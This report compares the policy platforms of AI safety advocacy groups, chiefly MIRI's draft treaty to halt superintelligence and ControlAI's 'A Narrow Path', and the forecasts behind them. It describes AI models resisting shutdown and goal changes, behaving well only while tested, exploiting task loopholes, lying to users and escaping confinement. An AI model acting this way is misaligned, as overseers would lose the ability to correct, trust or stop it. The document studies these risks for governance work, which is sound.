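# Policy platforms of AI safety advocacy organizations and the scenarios behind them

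## Beliefs about advanced AI that lead to different policies

AI safety advocacy organizations are nonprofits that press governments to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Some call for a treaty that would stop AI development. Others want laws that make large developers disclose their safety procedures, or tighter control over who can use the most advanced chips. An organization's policy platform is the set of measures it publicly asks governments to adopt, and each measure is an ask.

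These groups disagree about policy partly because they expect different things from the technology. Many take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically important abilities. They differ on how soon it might come, how abruptly, and whether anyone would know how to control it.

### Eight organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the eight, was founded in 2000 to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky soon concluded that such a system might not share human values, and MIRI turned most of its research to that problem. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time, and MIRI now campaigns to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. Two younger groups make similar demands. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a nonprofit that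 drafts bills, produces videos and lobbies politicians in Britain and the United States. PauseAI is a volunteer movement with national chapters. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

The other five ask for less drastic measures or mainly produce research. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* lists research, support for other researchers and advice to policymakers. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded while in high school, now works from Washington and Sacramento on legislation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started inside the University of Oxford and became independent in 2021. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank founded in 2023, according to Failure First's directory entry *The Institute for AI Policy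 and Strategy (IAPS)*. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*.

| Organization | Founded | Country | Legal form | Main audience | Central ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | United States | Charity and research institute | Policymakers and the public | Stop AI development until researchers solve alignment |
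| ControlAI | Not stated | United Kingdom, with a US arm | Nonprofit company; lobbying body in the US | Legislators | Prohibit superintelligence |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands | Volunteer movement; registered charity | The public and governments | Pause training of the most capable general AI |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | United States | Charity and research institute | Researchers, policymakers, industry | Guidelines for safe development and deployment |
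| Encode | 2020 | United States | Lobbying body | State legislatures and Congress | Transparency and audit laws for leading developers |
| GovAI | 2018 | United Kingdom | Nonprofit research institute | Governments and AI companies | No single ask; research on regulation and security |
| IAPS | 2023 | United States | Think tank under a charity | Policymakers and industry leaders | Chip policy, security and government readiness |
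| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | United States | Lobbying body | US policymakers | A federal framework that protects the public and leaves room for innovation |

US tax law separates 501(c)(3) charities, which may lobby only to a limited extent, from 501(c)(4) organizations, which may make lobbying their main work. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety are charities, and IAPS operates under one, the think tank Rethink Priorities. Congress.wiki lists Encode as a 501(c)(4), Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists ARI as one, and ControlAI's US arm is one too. An organization's legal form doesn't reliably indicate how sweeping its proposals are. MIRI, a charity, has the most sweeping proposal of the eight, while Encode lobbies for much narrower laws.

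### Timelines

Timelines are views about when AI will match or exceed humans across most cognitive work. They matter for policy because some measures take years to put in place. A new regulator needs a statute, a budget, staff and some years of practice, and a treaty needs negotiation and ratification. Anyone who expects human-level AI within three years has reason to favour measures that work at once, such as better security at the leading AI companies or reporting duties under existing powers. Someone who expects it in twenty years has time to build institutions that mature slowly.

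Which policies people favor depends largely on whose forecasts they believe. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (March 2025) that people inside AI companies commonly expected superintelligence in two or three years, while the median guess among machine learning researchers was a couple of decades. She warned that companies have an incentive to create hype, but still advised acting as if very powerful AI could come soon.

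In July 2026, Fortune (2026) put artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that handles most kinds of mental work roughly as well as a person does) "as little as three years away", or 2029. That is the early end of a range, and the article does not distinguish AGI from superintelligence, although years could separate the two. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Revanur said that the US president elected in 2028 could be in office when AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but she also allowed for longer timelines. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives no date. It cites GovAI's founding premise that AI would probably transform the world "in the coming decades" and says the question is no longer whether this will happen.

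Short timelines do not automatically favour modest measures, because an enforced halt to work that advances AI toward superintelligence, with no fixed end date, would change the timeline. MIRI's reasoning depends on this. It argues that, on the present course, companies will build AI smarter than people before researchers learn how to make it pursue the goals they intend. This claim concerns only which happens first, so it could be true whether superintelligence is five or thirty years away.

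### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The case for a fast takeoff is that AI may learn to do AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained an AI able to replace its own researchers would already have the hardware to run a great many copies. The copies would work without rest on better algorithms, and the improved system would then do the next round of research. One investigation she cites estimated that AI would go from matching humans at this work to vastly exceeding them in less than a year.

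Critics answer that AI may improve only as fast as people can build data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that better algorithms can raise performance on existing hardware. She also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks runaway self-improvement is possible, but that AI is more likely to become gradually more useful to the people who develop it. Machine learning researchers are divided on the question. In a 2023 survey, 53% of them gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

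The speed of AI progress matters for policy because it affects whether governments can correct their mistakes. If progress is gradual, a government can see a weak rule fail on a system of modest ability and write a better one. If takeoff happens over months, the first serious failure may involve a system that nobody can switch off.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper published by the research group Forethought, estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the number of AI "researchers" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. If both trends last until AI research effort equals the human total, the paper projects a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Institutions would not speed up to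 match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and a legislature that sits once a year would face a decade of change between sessions. The estimate extrapolates trends measured before March 2025, and the paper predicts slower gains in fields that depend on physical experiments.

### Compute thresholds

A rule meant to catch dangerous systems before anyone builds them needs a quantity that officials can measure in advance. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. PauseAI (2024) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as part of its definition of a system "more powerful than GPT-4". A system would also meet the definition if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or if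 its capabilities were expected to exceed GPT-4's.

As algorithms improve, models of a given capability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. On that trend, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP now would need about 4 × 10^22 in five years (10^25 / 3^5), far below PauseAI's threshold. The reduction would be 27-fold after three years and more than three billion-fold after twenty, though the trend is unlikely to last that long.

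The choice of threshold therefore depends on timelines. A threshold written into law can serve as a stopgap for a few years, but a long halt needs further measures. PauseAI's proposal anticipates that training a potentially superintelligent model could one day cost only a few thousand dollars, and it suggests limits on advances in computer hardware and on the publication of new training algorithms. These restrictions are much heavier than a cap on a handful of very large training runs.

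### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, the methods exist or soon will, and the main danger is that a company will skip them. Disclosure, outside audits and legal liability discourage companies from doing so.

If alignment is hard, the same measures are insufficient. A test can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to fix it. A sufficiently capable model might also recognize the test and behave well until it is over. PauseAI says in its proposal that relying fully on evaluations is not enough, and that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case governments should never allow the training of such systems. MIRI, which regards human extinction as the default outcome of superintelligence, wants to stop development until researchers have solved the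 problem.

ControlAI's statement that "we do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us" falls between these two positions. It describes present knowledge, so someone could accept it and still think the problem fairly tractable. Whether it justifies a prohibition then depends on how soon such AI could arrive, because not knowing matters less if researchers have twenty years left to learn.

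### The route to catastrophe

People who agree on all of this can still want different laws because they fear different events. Four routes to harm come up repeatedly in the debate, and they roughly match the four sources of risk that the Center for AI Safety uses.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Because the danger comes from the system itself, keeping it out of the wrong hands does not help, and policies focus on limiting what developers may build. Misuse is deliberate harm done by people with the help of AI, such as making a biological weapon. Because this danger depends mostly on the user, the natural measures restrict who can access dangerous capabilities and protect models from theft. IAPS takes this approach. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, lists denying advantages to adversaries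 among its three aims.

Racing between states or firms makes every other danger worse, because whoever slows down to be careful loses ground. Preventing this calls for agreements that bind all the competitors, with some way to check compliance. PauseAI wants a global pause because it does not expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage alone for long. Accidents can happen without malice and without a system that has its own goals. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a company that, under commercial pressure, installs an unreliable system in critical infrastructure. Other industries already use the usual remedies for such failures, which are safety standards and incident reporting.

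A policy that reduces one risk from AI can increase another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever controls superintelligence could use it to seize power, and recommends that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI. Someone worried mainly about bioweapons would want fewer people to have that access. Encode lists bioweapons, harm to children, the erosion of liberty and AI that escapes human control in its mission statement, so it has to balance these risks against each other in its platform.

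### One law, two futures

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act broadly require developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans. Such a requirement is a transparency measure and doesn't limit what a company may build.

If alignment is easy and progress is gradual, such a law can achieve a lot. Outside researchers compare one company's plan with its competitors' and point out what is missing. Employees can tell when managers depart from the plan. Failures happen in systems still weak enough to correct, and each reported failure gives legislators grounds for a stricter law before much stronger models arrive. Illinois, acting after California and New York, has already gone further by requiring third-party audits.

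If alignment is hard and takeoff lasts six months, the same law achieves little, and a catastrophe could happen even if the developer complies in full. Suppose the developer publishes an honest plan, runs every test in it, and finds that the new model pursues goals nobody intended. Nobody knows how to fix this, but a competitor is a few weeks behind, so the developer trains the next model anyway. The law gives no official the power to prevent this. Under New York's duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours, officials would learn of the problem quickly, but they would still need a new legal power to act on it, and the legislature might not sit again before the takeoff was over.

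If alignment is hard but progress is slow, a disclosure law would matter mostly as a source of evidence, since published failures could persuade legislators that disclosure is too weak. If alignment is easy but takeoff is fast, the plans that matter are the ones companies adopt before takeoff begins.

Qureshi asked Revanur whether Encode's legislative work could succeed if AGI came within a few years. Revanur conceded that many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. She said the real gain was regulatory capacity in well-resourced states that could "activate on short timelines" if the federal government failed to act. Her argument is strongest if powerful AI comes soon but then improves over several years. In a six-month takeoff, that capacity would help only if the states already had the power to stop a training run.

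### Stated and implied beliefs

Few organizations publish a full set of expectations, so the beliefs behind a platform fall into two kinds. Stated beliefs are expectations the organization has published in its own name, such as ControlAI's sentence about control. Idealist's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a profile written in the think tank's own voice, includes another, that AI and AGI "are poised to bring transformative change over the coming years".

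An implied belief is an expectation that an organization has not published but that must hold for its policy proposals to make sense. Such beliefs have to be inferred carefully. For example, PauseAI could hold very short timelines even though it wants every UN member state to sign a treaty, which seems to imply that enough time remains to negotiate one. This would not be a contradiction, because the same proposal urges individual countries to pause right now.

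This report attributes a staff member's forecast to that person, not to the organization. Revanur is Encode's president, but her remark about 2028 is not Encode's forecast, and Encode's mission statement gives no date. This rule makes the account of organizations' views less specific, because individuals often speak more precisely than their employers publish.

Advocacy groups also choose policies based on what they think can pass, not only on what they believe about AI. An incrementalist group seeks limited measures that can pass now and be strengthened later, but its members may fear the same future as people who demand a halt. Encode cosponsored California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, before sponsoring SB 53, a narrower bill that the governor signed. SB 53 therefore reflects what could pass in California at least as much as what Encode expects from AI.

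## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI published a draft treaty that its authors do not expect governments to adopt soon, whereas Encode narrowed its California bill to one that could pass. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. All four authors work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how such a halt could operate.

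*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. The draft agreement, released in November 2025, proposes what governments should do if that is true.

### What MIRI expects

In *The Problem*, a web page that sets out its case, MIRI declines to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. The page offers little evidence for this range beyond the companies' stated goals and the pace of recent progress. Its newest example is a model OpenAI released in September 2024, so the earliest date in the range may already have come. Scher and colleagues add that the field went in five years from programs that couldn't hold a conversation to models that solve hard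 exam questions.

Five years of fast progress are weak grounds for predicting the next five, especially if that progress depends on spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate. MIRI's plan holds up fairly well against this objection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same team, lists the assumptions behind a halt, which require only that dangerous AI arrive within years or decades rather than centuries.

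MIRI also expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went in a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, that developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, and that an AI that does AI research can speed up its own improvement.

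But Go suits machine learning unusually well because its rules are exact, a program can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a clear winner. Drug research has no comparable simulator. MIRI pictures superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking 10,000 times faster than people, which would fit about 200 years of thought into a week. It concedes that the need for experiments would stop technology from advancing 10,000 times faster, but it expects such minds to avoid much of the delay through simulation, careful planning and very small machines that run experiments quickly. The main disagreement is over how much delay would remain, and MIRI supports its answer with analogies instead of measurements. Barnett and Scher assume only that the step from roughly human to superhuman ability takes less than a decade.

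MIRI's platform depends most on its belief that alignment is very hard. An AI that finishes long, complicated tasks has to keep pursuing its objective when obstacles appear, as the chess program Stockfish does without any feelings about its opponent. People who try to switch the AI off or change its goal are obstacles too. Yet developers cannot choose that goal precisely. They adjust billions of numbers until a network behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who crave junk food. Developers also cannot rely on trial and error, because an AI too weak to take over faces different choices from one that could succeed, and the stronger system's first failure might leave no chance to try again.

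The evolution analogy is open to challenge because evolution could act only on survival and reproduction, whereas developers choose the training data, study a network's internals and retrain it when it misbehaves. MIRI grants that deep learning is less random than natural selection, but warns that training against dangerous thoughts may merely hide them. Scher and colleagues cite current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them, which gives MIRI's view some support. These cases show that training is imprecise, a much weaker claim than that a superintelligence would turn against its makers.

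MIRI says alignment could take "multiple generations of researchers". The best reply is that AI systems could do much of the research. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this aim before the company disbanded it, and Anthropic's alignment researchers pursue it now. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if the companies had a detailed version and acted far more cautiously than the field does today. They object that early AI may be too weak to solve the problem, while AI strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to rely on automated research, but it doesn't show that alignment will take generations.

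MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI argues that almost any unintended goal would give a superintelligence reason to use the energy and matter that people need to live, and to remove possible rivals. Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would still gain by trading with people, since in economics a stronger party can benefit from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once cars did the work better.

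A probability of extinction above 90% requires near certainty at every step. Suppose extinction requires that companies build superintelligence, that it has the wrong goals, that it can defeat human resistance, and that it leaves no survivors. If each step had a 90% probability given the ones before it, the total would be about 66%. To reach 90%, each would need a probability of more than 97%. MIRI responds that a great many goals and strategies lead to extinction, so doubt about the details barely lowers the total. Other experts are mostly less confident. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

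Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk would justify the treaty, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. That argument could persuade many more people, but it also makes the treaty's drawbacks matter more. Someone who puts the risk at 90% would accept almost any halt that might work, while someone who puts it at 10% would have more reason to consider how much of the risk the treaty would remove, what benefits of AI it would delay, and whether enforcing it could start a war.

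### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they settle for compute thresholds. Any unauthorized run that exceeds the thresholds counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

| Training compute | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilization | Time on the authors' assumptions |
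|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring and advance approval | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) | 6 months | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them running at 40% of full speed would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, and each higher threshold takes ten times as long as the one before. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed, and 50% utilization. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored because, under either set of assumptions, their owner could reach the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the threshold at which all training is banned.

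A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block the other's project. Inspectors could also pause a run that showed worrying results. The draft allows exemptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

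The absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold PauseAI proposed in 2024, and below the roughly 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Companies could keep running them, and no government could recall those that anyone can download. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from making these models much more capable.

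### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training is only enforceable if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and have it monitored at a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but a firm with 30 chips in its office would probably have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

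Large sites are hard to hide because of their visible bulk, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text.

Small chip clusters are the weak point in the treaty's enforcement. MIRI says that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, yet by its own figures 100 H100s could complete a prohibited 10^24 FLOP training run in 117 days. It also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Sales records, informants and sting operations would help find hidden clusters, but missing even one of 100 chips could allow a run that breaks the treaty's absolute limit.

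New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. By default, the draft also bars countries outside the treaty from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them, which gives them a reason to join.

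Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted work from training. Their tools would include cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared workloads. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because 2025 training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

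It is harder to tell whether an existing model is doing prohibited research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The draft's focus on training depends on that judgement, which is now more than a year old. Once a model can automate much of AI research, a halt must also control how people use it, and the authors acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive.

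### Restrictions on research

The threefold yearly fall in compute needs described earlier, which Scher and colleagues also use, would soon undermine the limits on chips. To keep pace, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. After a little over four years at this rate, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP could match what takes 10^24 FLOP now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own, equal to roughly two years' progress at the average rate.

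The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The research restrictions follow from MIRI's belief that alignment may take decades, since compute thresholds alone could not sustain a halt that long.

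Each government would set up an agency to penalize banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But the authors admit that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. Other approaches to AI might need far fewer chips.

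One legal precedent is American nuclear law, which treats certain weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution permits this, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Another precedent relied on incentives. In the 1990s, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

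### Inspections and the two-country council

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. The head of that body could change thresholds in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because of how quickly rivals could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

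A country with credible evidence of a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The two countries' independent intelligence operations might still expose a secret project, as might whistleblowers, whom all members would have to protect and offer asylum.

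### Force and withdrawal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks a single comparable failure with superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built the system, no matter where they built it. Scher and colleagues compare the danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

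The draft therefore lets any member act against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, when credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council come first except in emergencies. Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes are last resorts. A state that uses force must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not seek territory or regime change. Other members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. The council reviews each action afterwards, though its consensus rule seems to let either power block a finding against itself.

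This article depends more than any other on MIRI's view of alignment. If developers had a fair chance of controlling superintelligence, a country building it would be seeking an advantage over its rivals, and an attack on its data centres would look like an ordinary preventive war. The promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep if the United States and China, both nuclear powers, attacked each other's facilities.

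A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it still would not be free to build superintelligence. Before leaving, it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still use force against it. These terms were designed with North Korea in mind, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb. The agreement has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success in alignment research, wide agreement that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

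### The off switch

More immediately, MIRI asks governments to gain the ability to stop AI development, even if they don't use it yet. Barnett and Scher call this ability an off switch and their main ask. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls it the top immediate priority for the international community. Governments would identify the important AI projects, track the relevant chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide who has authority to order a shutdown. A first version might cover only the United States.

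People who doubt that AI will turn against its makers might still want an off switch, because it could help governments respond to terrorists with dangerous models or to a malfunction in which many AI systems flood the internet with traffic. Deciding when to use it would be difficult. Barnett and Scher note that false alarms would be costly and that a late shutdown could mean extinction. For someone who expects gradual progress with visible warnings, an off switch may be enough for now. MIRI believes that nobody can predict the point of no return and that waiting is probably fatal, so it supports an off switch only as a step toward a halt that follows soon.

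### Four ways governments might respond

Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop AI development and later use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies leading development and governments mostly leaving them alone. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of four bad outcomes in each scenario, including "lock-in", in which harmful conditions such as a global dictatorship become permanent.

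| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and they follow largely from how the two describe each scenario. The "low" risk of loss of control under a halt, for example, assumes that the halt holds. They reject a national project mainly because they expect any superintelligence it produced to be misaligned, in which case it would not matter which country won the race. They think Light-Touch cannot last because governments will step in once AI affects military power, and they doubt that mutual sabotage would stay stable. They prefer a halt, but list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks because it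 leaves open how development would eventually resume.

### The path to adoption

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, although they believe it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated both caveats when the paper appeared under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its authors are not policy experts, may have made foolish mistakes and regard the treaty as a starting point.

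MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement argues that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support. It also outlines a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before large training runs. They would then test verification methods and negotiate binding limits, which would become the full agreement as other countries joined. The time gained would go to alignment research and other problems, such as mass unemployment and concentrated power.

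The draft treaty can be criticized for giving governments too much power, but it may also be too permissive. It calls for centralizing chips and tracking scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone manages to align the system, which MIRI considers very unlikely. The draft may be too permissive because it lets countries keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could quickly restart large-scale training. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, and they concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

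Two rival governments are also unlikely to complete so many steps in time if superhuman AI arrives within a year or two, which MIRI does not rule out. If it takes ten years, the governments would have time to negotiate, but the thresholds drafted in 2025 would probably be too high by then.

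## ControlAI's plan to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years

*A Narrow Path* (2024) sets out ControlAI's plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence and the kinds of AI most likely to lead to it, and says that other AI development could continue. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the reasoning behind the plan in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would stop almost all training of large AI models.

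### The 2023 compute cap

Miotti's earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, relied mainly on limiting computing power. It called for a worldwide ban on AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, the same figure MIRI later chose as its absolute limit. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal if their developers followed rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so companies would have had to give up existing models above the limit. MIRI's draft lets companies keep running those models.

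The treaty also banned human-level AI, however little computing power it needed. Governments would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the 10^24 limit, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved. If compute needs fall threefold a year, as in the estimate described earlier, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start would take only 10^21 after a little over six years. To keep the ban equally strict, governments would then have to prohibit everything the treaty at first only regulated. An international agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

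A year later, Miotti still considered computing power the best available proxy for an AI's ability, but he no longer wanted policy to rely on it alone. He told the Future of Life Institute that algorithms were steadily improving and that a finished model can perform better if it uses more computation on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 did. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds rules about AI systems' capabilities.

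### Three phases

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, because Miotti expects competition between countries and companies to weaken national rules. In Phase 2, scientists learn how to build powerful AI that people can control.

The main institution in Phase 1 would be an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor stocks of AI chips and check that each country enforced the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development) would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. Sharing the results is meant to give countries a reason to join. The podcast's host asked whether a country such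 as Nigeria could count on those benefits, since a medical discovery might also help someone make a weapon. Miotti conceded that GUARD might release some results only to governments.

Phase 2 depends on a science of intelligence that does not yet exist. Miotti compares today's understanding of intelligence to the study of heat before thermometers. People can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but they have no scale for measuring an AI's intelligence, so they cannot calculate before training what it will be able to do. With such a scale, governments could estimate where AI becomes too powerful to control and keep it well below that point, as engineers build a safety margin into a bridge.

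A single scale of AI ability may not exist, because an AI can outperform experts at one task and fail at a simpler one. Miotti suggests starting by directly comparing AI systems with people doing the same remote jobs. The aim of Phase 2 is AI that transforms science and the economy while remaining a tool. That aim doesn't include superintelligence, which the 2023 treaty would eventually have allowed.

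### The prohibited abilities

Phase 0 prohibits superintelligence itself and three other kinds of AI. Miotti gave most of these examples in the podcast:

| Prohibition | What it would stop | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks | Specialized tools for science and medicine |
| AI that improves AI | GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5 | Software that transcribes a meeting about AI development |
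| AI that can escape its environment | A model able to break out of the computer system that confines it | A model whose developer has removed or contained that ability |
| AI without predictable limits | A general model that might help make biological weapons, unless its developer can show otherwise | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

Each of the last three prohibitions protects the rest of the plan. If AI systems can improve one another, a model that begins within the legal limits may soon exceed them. If a model can leave the system that confines it, restrictions inside that system no longer constrain it. If nobody can predict what a model will do, a regulator cannot know whether it has either of these abilities.

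The ban on AI that improves AI makes most sense if self-improvement is the main danger. Miotti fears an "intelligence explosion", a fast takeoff driven by AI systems that improve one another. If progress instead depends mainly on new data centres, limits on computing power would provide most of the same protection, and there would be less reason to forbid a research tool that companies value highly. But ControlAI's argument does not require certainty about a fast takeoff, because even a modest chance of runaway self-improvement would matter if one case could defeat every other safeguard.

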